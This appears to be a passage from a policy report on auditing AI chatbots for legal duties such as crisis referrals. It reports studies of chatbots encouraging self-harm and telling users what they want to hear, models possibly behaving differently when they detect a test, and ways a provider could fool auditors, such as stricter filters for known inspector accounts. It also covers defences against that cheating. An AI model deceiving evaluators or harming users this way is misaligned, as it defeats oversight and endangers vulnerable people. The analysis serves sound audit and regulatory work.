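Liao and colleagues tested crisis referrals by Replika, three Character.AI characters, and four general chatbots through their public interfaces. Six simulated users, aged 13 to 68, talked to each of them ten times with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and ten times with a plan.

| | No crisis referral, user without a plan | No crisis referral, user with a plan |
|---|---|---|
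| Companion apps | 227 of 240 conversations | 197 of 240 |
| General chatbots | 41 of 240 | 8 of 240 |

The pass criterion was lenient, since a referral in any of the 20 turns counted. In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter activated only at turn 18, after the user had described a plan at length, and the chatbot continued as before in the next turn.

These numbers matter for the crisis rules in California and other states because misses on this scale are strong evidence against any operator whose published protocol promises referrals. They don't by themselves prove a violation of California law, because the test simulated users in Singapore, some of their messages were in the local variety of English, and an operator could run different safeguards for American accounts. With failures this common, a California investigator could check whether American accounts have the same problem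 in a few dozen conversations.

The same study is relevant to the duty to take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm. Five or more instances of harmful behaviour appeared in 77% to 93% of conversations with the companion apps, 83% with Grok 4.3, 36% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% with GPT-5.5 and 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. This gap suggests that better safeguards are available, though a small operator could argue that it can't afford what OpenAI and Anthropic spend. The test can't show what measures the companies took, and only two of the six simulated users were minors, the group that Adam's Law protects.

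Weilnhammer and colleagues found some evidence that operators could do more. They took conversations that had turned concerning, replaced the chatbot's first bad reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The improvement is modest, but it came from changing one message, which an output filter could plausibly do. Scores also differed widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and the rest scored higher. A regulator couldn't use these scores as findings against a product, since the researchers tested the models through the API and no law sets a maximum score. The models are also at least a generation old.

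Some duties concern the app's design more than the wording of its replies, and an inspector can test them by using the app on a phone. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues followed a script to test Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. On each app, they opened an account, explored the free features, then paid for a subscription and tried to cancel it. Two people independently annotated most of each recorded session. The team found 276 "dark patterns", designs that steer users toward choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. A typical one was a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X".

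When the researchers wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's chatbot pleaded with them not to go and said it would miss them. Connecticut will ban very similar pleas in conversations with minors from January 2027. One message to a new account shows that Nomi could produce such a plea at the time, but not how often it does so or how it responds to an account identified as a child's.

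Linky mixed messages from AI characters with messages from other human users, and the researchers couldn't always tell which was which. The AI notice that Article 50 requires is meant to prevent this confusion. The article didn't yet apply at the time, but an inspector who found the same screen today would have good evidence of a breach after a single visit.

Evidence of dark patterns is harder to use under EU law. Rauh and colleagues ask whether the patterns fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. That ban applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Counting buttons can't establish the distortion or the harm, so an authority would also need evidence about users.

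### A legal test with numbers

China has gone further than the American states or the EU in writing down what a test should look like. Its current national standard for generative AI services is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 indicates, but it carries more weight in practice. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the authorities before they launch, and the standard is meant to support that filing.

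The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state and harm to someone's mental health, and updates it at least monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random for a test graded by people and at least 1,000 for a test graded by software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two more banks have at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer.

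The last column of the table gives the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate for a service that barely passes, assuming the questions are independent.

| Test | Minimum sample | Bare pass | True failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 1,000 | 100 unsafe answers | 11.7% |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | 15 answered | 7.6% |
| Questions to answer | 300 | 15 refused | 7.6% |

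A service can pass the test while giving an unsafe answer to more than one question in ten. This is less serious than it sounds, because the questions are meant to provoke unsafe answers and ordinary users mostly ask about other things. The test also measures the model's output before any filter is applied, so users may see fewer unsafe answers than the test counts, and the result doesn't show what happens at the deployment interface.

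Pooling the 31 risks into one score is a more serious weakness. The standard requires only 20 questions on harm to physical or mental health. If the bank holds 2,000 questions, about 10 of those 20 would be among the 1,000 drawn. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm every time the subject came up would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but each risk would need many more questions, because even a perfect score on 10 questions is consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

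The pair of refusal tests is the best part of the design. A chatbot that refuses everything could pass almost any safety test, but it would fail this one because of the cap on wrongly refused questions. A test of California's crisis rule could likewise include conversations in which a teenager is fed up with homework and doesn't need a hotline.

Some of the standard's other rules are easier to check. For example, a service that trains on what users type must let them switch this off, and the standard suggests putting the option within four clicks of the main screen. An inspector can count the clicks but would need inside access to confirm that the switch stops the training.

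The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the sample sizes and methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

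## Does an API test show how the consumer product behaves?

Many researchers test models through the API because it is much faster than typing into an app. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this in their mental health study. An inspector could save weeks of work by doing the same, but could rely on the results only if the model answers through the API much as it does in the product. Several groups have measured how much the answers differ.

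### The same questions by two routes

In the most thorough comparison, Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini, sending identical questions to each company's website and to the closest matching model on its API. Their software waited until all the browser windows and API connections were ready, then submitted each question to both within seconds, so an update between the two answers is unlikely to explain a difference. Each trial used a fresh browser profile with memory switched off, and each question got a new chat. The team ran every question five times by each route between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

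The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed question sets for comparing models. Six cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, and the other three cover factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

All seven systems were less accurate in the product than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were also less consistent in the product, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the drop in accuracy from the API to the website was about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API.

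A small difference in scores can mean a large relative difference in failures. The bias benchmark checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different groups. The average score was 93.3% through the API and 91.1% in the product, so the products made about a third more errors (8.9% against 6.7%). GPT 5.3 Instant was an exception and scored higher in the product.

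The gap was much larger for sycophancy. The benchmark uses 100 personal disputes from an online forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the right. Each dispute also has a reversed version in which the writer is in the wrong. A chatbot fails if it tells both writers that they did nothing wrong. On average, chatbots failed on 20.9% of disputes through the API and 32.8% in the product.

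| System | API | API with hidden instructions added | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | Not tested | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | Not tested | 21.2% |

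For the third column, Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulating copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests for five of the systems. Across all nine benchmarks, this made the API answers about as inconsistent as the products', but the average accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. On sycophancy, the instructions moved the API result close to the product's for GPT 5.4, well past it for Gemini and further from it for Claude Opus. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could still explain much of the gap. But outside testers have only the copies, and can't rely on them to make the API behave like the product.

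The team also ran four models on two benchmarks while varying the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words and how long it reasons. The randomness settings never changed accuracy significantly, but the reasoning setting did in one of eight experiments. They didn't vary the settings on the sycophancy benchmark, where the gap was largest.

Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the API and the website ran the same version of a model, so part of the gap between their results may come from different versions. That matters to a scientist looking for the cause, but much less to an inspector, because if the website runs a different version, the API test still doesn't test what users get.

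None of the nine benchmarks measures a legal duty, which is a bigger limitation for inspectors, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a long conversation with a distressed teenager. The study also used paid accounts with memory off and web search disabled or discouraged, so it compared the API with a stripped-down product. The gap could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

### No fixed correction

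*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) offers evidence closer to a legal duty. It compared eight behaviours across interfaces and found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. A tester who relied on the API would have blamed OpenAI for failing to make referrals that chat users were getting. With ChatGPT-5, the differences were much smaller and the overall pattern reversed, with more harmful behaviours and fewer helpful ones in the chat product than through the API.

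The direction of the difference also varies between models in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored higher through the API (34.7, against 12.6 on the web), while Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (35.7, against 15.0 through the API). *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API than in the consumer products, where one might expect stricter safeguards.

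A tester has to measure the product itself because some models do better in the product than through the API and others do worse, even when they come from the same company. She can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount, such as three points, from every API score.

### The interface as a defence

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API, its interface for developers. The nonprofit said it got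 comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's reply is technically plausible. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that in a test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Through an API, a model normally searches the web only if the developer has enabled it. An answer based on training data alone can't reflect a polling place's move in September, so API users could easily get outdated answers that web users would not.

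But if that were the main cause, Claude should have done clearly better on the web, and the nonprofit says it didn't. The web check makes the finding hard to dismiss, because without it outsiders couldn't have told whether Claude was misinforming ordinary voters or only giving poor answers to developers who had left search off. Anthropic's defence would be stronger if the company named the inactive safeguards and showed how much they change the answers.

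Meta used a similar defence in February 2024, when it called a test that had used an API "meaningless". Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes the test, a workshop in which more than 40 election officials and AI experts posed 26 questions to five models. None of the models correctly said that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

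A company can easily raise this objection against any API test, and the studies above suggest that the objection will often be partly right. But companies also advertise benchmark scores when they launch a model, and customers and journalists take those scores to describe the product, even though testers often measure them through an API. A company that accepts this reading of good scores has a weak case for dismissing bad API results as irrelevant.

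### Choosing the interface and recording the settings

A compliance test should use the interface where the duty applies. For California's crisis rule, that means opening the operator's own app as a user would. Testing the model supplier's API misses the app's instructions and filters.

The API is still useful for a first pass. A tester could send it 10,000 messages in an afternoon, pick the 200 that drew the worst replies, and try those in the app. This finds failures quickly, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

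*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that OpenAI offers no API that returns the responses ChatGPT's web users see. A tester has to type prompts by hand or write software that operates a browser, and that software can introduce errors. Wang and colleagues found that one website turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so they had their software enter the text without pasting.

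Besides the screen recording, the tester should note the model name the product displays, the subscription plan, and whether memory, custom instructions and web search were on. Wang and colleagues also saved the complete web page for each response, which let them check later how their software had read it.

Someone testing through an API needs to record the exact model identifier. One that Wang and colleagues used, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", includes a date and so refers to a particular version. Another, "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", seems to refer to whichever version is current, so a tester who records only that name may not be able to tell later which model she tested.

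### How long a result lasts

Even recording the model's name carefully may not be enough. In November 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* found that Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed the pseudo-scientific claim about equally by both routes, scoring 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the same identifier still scored 75 through the API, but the web average had fallen to 5.5, with many zeros. A tester who had confirmed in November that the two routes agreed, and then used only the API, would have been badly wrong about the product.

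Products can also change in the middle of a study. States United's *AI and Elections* examined how ChatGPT and Google AI answered voters' questions before the 2026 midterms. CyberScoop reports that in February, between the first and second rounds, Google AI suddenly began answering election questions from incognito browser sessions with only links, instead of the written summaries it had given in the first round. Any findings about the accuracy of those summaries no longer described what incognito users saw.

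Personalization also limits what a test result shows, because a chatbot that draws on a user's history can give two people different replies to the same message. States United therefore tested a free ChatGPT account, an incognito session and an account with a browsing history separately. Results from a fresh account apply best to new users and are weak evidence of how a companion app would reply to someone who has confided in it every night for six months.

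California's no-memory default for children may reduce this problem from July 2027, because a new test account should then be more like a child's account in California than like an adult's long-standing account.

A tester should date every finding and stop treating it as current once the product changes. She can notice unannounced changes by sending the same small set of messages every week. If the replies shift by more than their usual variation, something has probably changed, though she can't tell from outside whether it was the model, the instructions or a filter. An old result can still prove that the operator broke the law on the day of the test, but it can't show whether the operator is still breaking it.

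### Rate limits and terms of service

Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in any three-hour period, to respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering their bot defences. Whenever they hit a limit anyway, they paused for two hours.

At that pace, a tester needs 25 days to run the 30,000 trials without a failure that would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, assuming each trial is a single message. If each trial is a conversation of 20 messages, the test takes 500 days. If the operator updates the product halfway through the 25-day test, the tester has 15,000 trials of each version, enough to rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 5,000 for each.

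She could open more accounts to go faster, but the operator may notice several accounts sending similar messages around the clock. Terms of service may also restrict browser automation, even for research. Wang and colleagues published their testing software but warn that other researchers may face legal or practical barriers to using it. The same rules keep out spammers and competitors, so a company can make large outside tests of its product slow or legally risky even if it has nothing particular to hide.

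Companies could offer approved testers higher limits and permission to automate. That would solve the speed problem, but the company would then know who was testing. Wang and colleagues also cite audits of social media platforms showing that the data a company gives researchers may not match what its users see.

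## Can a company pass a test without complying?

A company that knows who is testing its product can treat the tester better than everybody else. Volkswagen did this with about 590,000 diesel cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, which the laboratory tests missed even though their measurements were accurate. Under US law, such software is a defeat device.

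An AI service is in some ways easier to rig for a test than a car, because every test passes through the company's own servers. A chatbot's operator can see the account, the payment card, the network address and every word of the question, and can change the answer before sending it. A stricter output filter for a few accounts, or for a few hundred known questions, would be enough, so the operator doesn't need a second model. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, even if nobody at the company intends it.

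Meta learned how to pass a regulator's check, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were using the public library of ads on Facebook and Instagram to look for scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to internal documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months, staff were finding no scam ads in their own searches for days at a time, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement. Japan never imposed the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

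Meta replied that this was not misleading, since it removed the ads from its platforms and not just from the library. That is a fair point, and it makes the case milder than Volkswagen's. But the searches were no longer a reasonable sample of the ads that people in Japan saw. A regulator who wanted to know how many scams were left would have had to search for words that Meta didn't expect.

### Why known questions prove so little

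Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, define what an audit would need to remain valid despite this kind of behaviour. They consider a company, such as a lender, whose model gives yes-or-no answers, and an auditor who wants to know how much the share of people who get a yes differs between two groups. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model that gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked. Those answers must match because she could ask the questions again.

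An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the auditor's estimate is within ε of the true gap for every model that the company could keep or switch to and that agrees with the recorded answers. In symbols, |μ(*h*) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every such model *h*, where μ(*h*) is the model's true gap and μ̂ is the estimate.

Adding numbers to their example shows how demanding this is. Suppose group A has 200 applicants, and the lender refuses everyone in group B. The auditor asks about 100 random members of group A, and the lender approves 50, so she estimates a gap in approval rates of 50 percentage points, which is a good estimate for the model in use. The lender then changes its treatment of the 100 people she didn't ask about. The gap becomes 75 points if it approves them all and 25 if it refuses them all. The auditor can't tell which happened, even though she asked about half of group A.

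The lender can do this only because its model is flexible enough to treat each applicant separately. If the auditor knew that the model approved everyone above some income, the lender could not cheat, because she could find the cut-off among 200 applicants with about eight questions by halving the range each time.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that this kind of cleverness doesn't help against a model that can produce any pattern of answers. However the auditor chooses her questions, the range of gaps still possible afterwards is

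2 − (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that she asked about. The gap can run from −1 to 1, so a range of 2 means that she knows nothing. Asking about 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, and getting it down to 0.1 would take 95% of each group. Nobody can list all the messages that a chatbot might receive, so any test covers practically none of them.

This result describes a worst case. A random test still gives a good estimate for a company that doesn't change anything, and a company that cheats still needs a product people want to use. But the result means that no fixed list of questions, however carefully experts choose it, can certify a large model if the company is determined to cheat.

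A company can also cheat during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the company knows what the auditor would accept as plausible, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The paper suggests that the auditor keep a private set of examples with known correct answers. A company that changes its answers to look fair will get more of these examples wrong, and the auditor can detect the cheating if there are enough errors.

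In the experiments, this worked well only when the task was easy. For a model that judged whether celebrities in photographs were smiling, the gap that a company could hide shrank toward zero as the auditor used more examples. In the other three settings, a company could still hide some of the gap even when the auditor used 5,000 examples, because honest models also made many mistakes.

This defence works better for lending than for chatbots. A lender that cheats has to give some wrong answers, which a tester who knows the right answers in advance can detect. A companion app that cheats on a crisis test gives the tester the right answer, a referral, so the tester also needs to know what the app tells other users.

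### Hiding which questions count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, try to stop the company from learning which questions matter. They assume that a regulator can force the company to take part, and that the company will change any answers it likes in order to pass, without changing its product. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions split evenly between two groups, the company can hide one percentage point of excess gap between them by changing only two answers.

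Their protocol has four steps:

1. The regulator and the provider agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the regulator a cryptographic digest, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The regulator picks 400 questions at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
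4. The regulator calculates the gap from those 400 answers.

The provider never learns which 400 answers the regulator read. The regulator learns nothing about the other 1,600, which protects the provider's business secrets. The regulator includes a few "canaries" among the 400, which are questions whose honest answers it already knows from outside labellers or from the provider's public service. If the provider has changed the answer to a canary, the regulator can detect the change.

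A cheating provider now has to spread its changes over all 2,000 questions. It also has to overcorrect, since a random 400 may look worse than the whole set. The paper proves that the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it cuts the gap on the candidate set to

ε − √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*),

where ε is the gap the regulator allows and *n* is the number of audited questions about the smaller group.

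The researchers used data on credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech to simulate providers that wanted to hide half of the gap between groups in their models' predictions. In the COMPAS reoffending data, a model's predictions differed by 16.4 points between racial groups. The provider had to change 39 answers to pass an ordinary audit, and a regulator with 50 canaries caught it 68% of the time. Under the new protocol, the provider changed 156, and the regulator caught it 90% of the time. With five canaries, the new protocol raised detection from 11% to 21%.

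These gains may be overstated. The formula gives a number of changes that is certain to be enough, but a cheating provider may need far fewer. Making 156 changes removes the entire gap, while a normal approximation suggests that about 94 would give an 80% chance of passing in the COMPAS case. The regulator would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, not much more often than in the ordinary audit. There is still some benefit, because the provider can no longer be certain of passing.

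Cheating is hard to detect in any case when one group is small. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the questions, 50 canaries detected it less than 3% of the time.

The cryptography takes little computing time. Looking up an answer took about a millisecond in a 128-kibibyte database, which has room for a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds in an eight-gibibyte one. The provider's main burden is answering every candidate question, including the many whose answers nobody will read.

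As Godinot and colleagues acknowledge, the protocol can't stop the provider from behaving well only on the candidate set, because both sides know that set. This is a serious weakness for chatbots. The provider could run all the candidate questions through its most careful settings, and only canaries taken from the public product could reveal this. Even those would be weaker evidence than in lending, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two days even when the provider isn't cheating. The questions also have to be fixed in advance, which rules out simulated users who react to what the chatbot says. Letting the regulator send encrypted questions that the provider can't read would remove the need for a candidate set, but it is far slower.

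### Does the inspector get the same model as everybody else?

An inspector can also look for a switch directly by comparing the answers she gets through her official access with those an ordinary customer gets. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Researchers developed versions of it for language models mainly to catch hosting companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether two interfaces run the same model. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times and counts how often two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. If the model is the same, replies from different interfaces should match about as often as replies from the same interface. To see how large a difference chance alone can produce, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the replies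 between the two groups and recalculate the difference. She flags the interfaces if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed more than a different model would have.

Newer tests need less text or catch subtler cheating. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make trivial choices, such as picking a number from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, so fifty answers to each of five such questions make a usable fingerprint. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It uses the advertised model's weights to score how unlikely each reply would be if that model had written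 it. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for the shift and counts the replies whose scores still stand out.

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests | Cost per audit | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Replies from a trusted copy | About 250 | Under $1 | Median of 77% for altered versions of a model |
| Miao and colleagues | Replies from a trusted copy | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 | High across 240 pairings of 16 models, if the host replaces every reply |
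| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | 200 | Under $0.16, plus a few minutes of computing | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, if the host replaces a tenth of replies |

The result in the last row is a real advance, because adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected a 10% substitution under the same conditions. On 26 endpoints with no apparent substitution, *API-TAIL* raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. Outsiders also can't use it on models whose weights are secret, such as those behind ChatGPT.

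All tests of this kind are prone to false alarms, because honest hosts run the same model with different settings. *KBF* (2026) cites a comparison of 34 pairs of hosts, each pair offering the same model, in which 10 pairs differed more from each other than different models did. Miao and colleagues found that a small change in configuration is enough to trigger their test for some models.

This matters less when an inspector compares two accounts on one product, because she wants to know whether her official account has different hidden instructions from a customer's. She should also compare several ordinary accounts with each other, because companies sometimes give customers different versions for innocent reasons.

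A company can also cheat without switching models, which is a more serious problem. Suppose it runs the same model for everyone but applies a stricter crisis filter to the inspector's account. Both accounts would answer alike when asked to pick a number, so every test in the table would miss the difference. The inspector has to compare the behaviour the law regulates. If the app misses 10% of crisis referrals for ordinary users and 2% for the inspector, she needs about 140 conversations from each type of account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1% and 0.2%, she needs about 1,500 from each.

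Inspectors can also look for model changes that coincide with an audit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can change which word it produces. A tester can therefore watch for changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only the model's text. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints. An inspector could run it before, during and after an announced audit. A change that appeared on the first day and reversed after the last would be suspicious, though not proof of cheating. The method suits APIs better than consumer apps, which rarely let users adjust the randomness.

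### Undercover accounts and fresh questions

The remaining defences are simpler, and probably more useful for chatbots. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would screen for defeat devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

An inspector can run the equivalent of a road test by using an undercover account. She uses an ordinary phone, a home internet connection, and a payment card that isn't traceable to her office. If she needs 140 conversations, she can spread them over 14 accounts, so that each appears to belong to a slightly talkative customer. A company that can't identify the inspectors has to meet the requirements for every user to be sure of passing.

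This works only for failures that are fairly common. Ruling out a very rare failure requires 30,000 conversations without a failure, which would take 3,000 such accounts. Age checks also make testing harder. An adult inspector can set a test phone to a child's age bracket but can't easily pass as a child on a system that analyses faces.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. Where the law allows it, an inspector could do the undercover work first and give notice afterwards. She could then compare her record of the product's ordinary behaviour with what the company shows her.

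Inspectors also need to replace their questions, because a question sent through an account the company can identify may stay in its logs permanently. The European Commission can prevent this during its own evaluations by having logging switched off. Publishing a failed transcript also reveals the question, but an inspector can use this to check a claimed fix by publishing half of the questions and withholding the rest. If the company announces a fix and failures then drop from 20% to 1% on the published half but only to 18% on the withheld half, the fix hardly extends beyond the published questions. China's standard for generative AI has the company build its own question bank, so a pass can't rule out that the company fixed the product only for those questions.

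Records of real use are a good check on any test, because a company can't easily rewrite millions of old conversations. It might still delete the worst ones before handing the records over. An inspector can look for such deletions by checking whether the records include her own undercover conversations with the chatbot. Suppose she has saved 50 in which the chatbot failed, and the company has deleted one in ten of its failures without knowing which were hers. The chance that all 50 are still in the records is about 0.5%.

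None of this deters a company that loses nothing by trying to cheat. If the fine for failing a test is *F*, and a company that cheats has a probability *p* of getting caught, cheating saves money on average unless the extra penalty for deception is more than *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*. That is four times the original fine if the chance of detection is 20%, and a third of the fine if the chance is 75%. The calculation leaves out reputation and the cost of fixing the product, but it shows why the penalty for misleading an inspector must be heavy when detection is weak.

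Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, or about $7,300 per car in total. Companies do respond to large penalties. When Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company began verifying advertisers.

Proving deception is harder than proving a violation. Volkswagen's software had no innocent purpose, but an AI company whose product behaved better for an inspector could say that her account happened to be in a trial of a new filter, or that its defences against bots treat heavy users differently, and either might be true. To find out, the inspector would need the company's configuration records and internal messages. Reuters, for example, learned what Meta was doing in Japan from internal documents.

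## Can a company prove compliance without revealing its model?

Configuration records could settle such disputes, but companies have good reasons to keep them private. Weights cost a great deal to train, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Competitors could reuse a product's hidden instructions. Logs contain what users typed, including children's messages about suicide. But an inspector can't rely on records that the company has selected.

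Cryptography can reduce the conflict between proving compliance and keeping a model secret. A company can commit to a specific safety filter in advance without publishing it, and later attach evidence to each answer showing that the same filter checked it.

### Commitments, proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic commitment fixes a file without showing it. The company adds a long random number *r* to the file *m* and publishes the hash of the two together:

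*c* = H(*m*, *r*)

Nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that gives the same hash. If a regulator gets *m* and *r*, she can recompute the hash and check whether the company has given her the original file. Without the random number, a competitor who guessed an app's hidden instructions could confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the hashes.

A commitment doesn't show that the company uses the file, since it could commit to a careful crisis filter in January and run a cheaper one in February.

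A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It lets a company convince a checker that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. For a filter, the company would prove that it has a file matching the published hash, and that running this file on the user's message and the chatbot's draft gives the reply the user received.

Roughly, the company's software breaks the calculation into a huge number of additions and multiplications, encodes all the intermediate results as polynomials, and commits to them. Two of these polynomials are identical if every step is correct and differ if any step is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the checker compares them at one of *N* points, chosen at random, cheating goes undetected with probability at most *d*/*N*. If *d* is a million and *N* is 2¹²⁴, that is less than one in 10³¹.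 The checker can therefore detect a single wrong multiplication without repeating the calculation, and random masking keeps the values she sees from revealing anything about the filter. A hash function usually picks the points, so the company can make the proof alone and anyone can check it years later.

A trusted execution environment is a secure part of a processor or cloud server. Even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change a program running inside it. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, called the measurement. The hardware can then sign an attestation that a program with this measurement turned a particular input into a particular output.

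The program runs almost normally, so an attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the checker has to trust the hardware. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this means relying on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly, for example from timing.

### A crisis filter with evidence attached

Suppose the small company behind the fifteen-year-old's companion app has a crisis filter. The filter reads the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and adds a crisis line to the reply if the message suggests suicidal thoughts.

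1. The company commits to the filter and publishes the hash.
2. An auditor examines the filter under a confidentiality agreement, confirms that it matches the hash, and tests it on conversations the company has never seen. Her public report gives the results and the hash.
3. The girl writes that nobody would notice if she was gone. The company's server runs the filter and sends the reply with a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation.
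4. Software on her phone, or an inspector later, checks this evidence against the audit report.

In the hardware version, the auditor computes the measurement from the program she reviewed and publishes it. Either way, the evidence no longer matches if the company replaces the filter after the audit or edits the reply after the filter has run.

The evidence has to cover the girl's actual message as well as the reply. Otherwise, the company could run the filter on a harmless question about pizza and get valid evidence for a reply that lacks a crisis line. The evidence probably has to cover the earlier conversation too, since "I've decided to do it tonight" could, on its own, be about homework.

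### What working systems cost

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents software that organises zero-knowledge audits. In its example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved model calculated a credit score, without revealing the model. On a desktop workstation, each proof took about 7.8 seconds for image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters. The time hardly varied because the software padded each classifier's calculation to the same size. A proof for a model with 110 parameters took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as the calculation itself.

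Language models are thousands of times larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Without GPUs, proofs are slow even for very old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2 Large on 16 tokens of text took 526 seconds.

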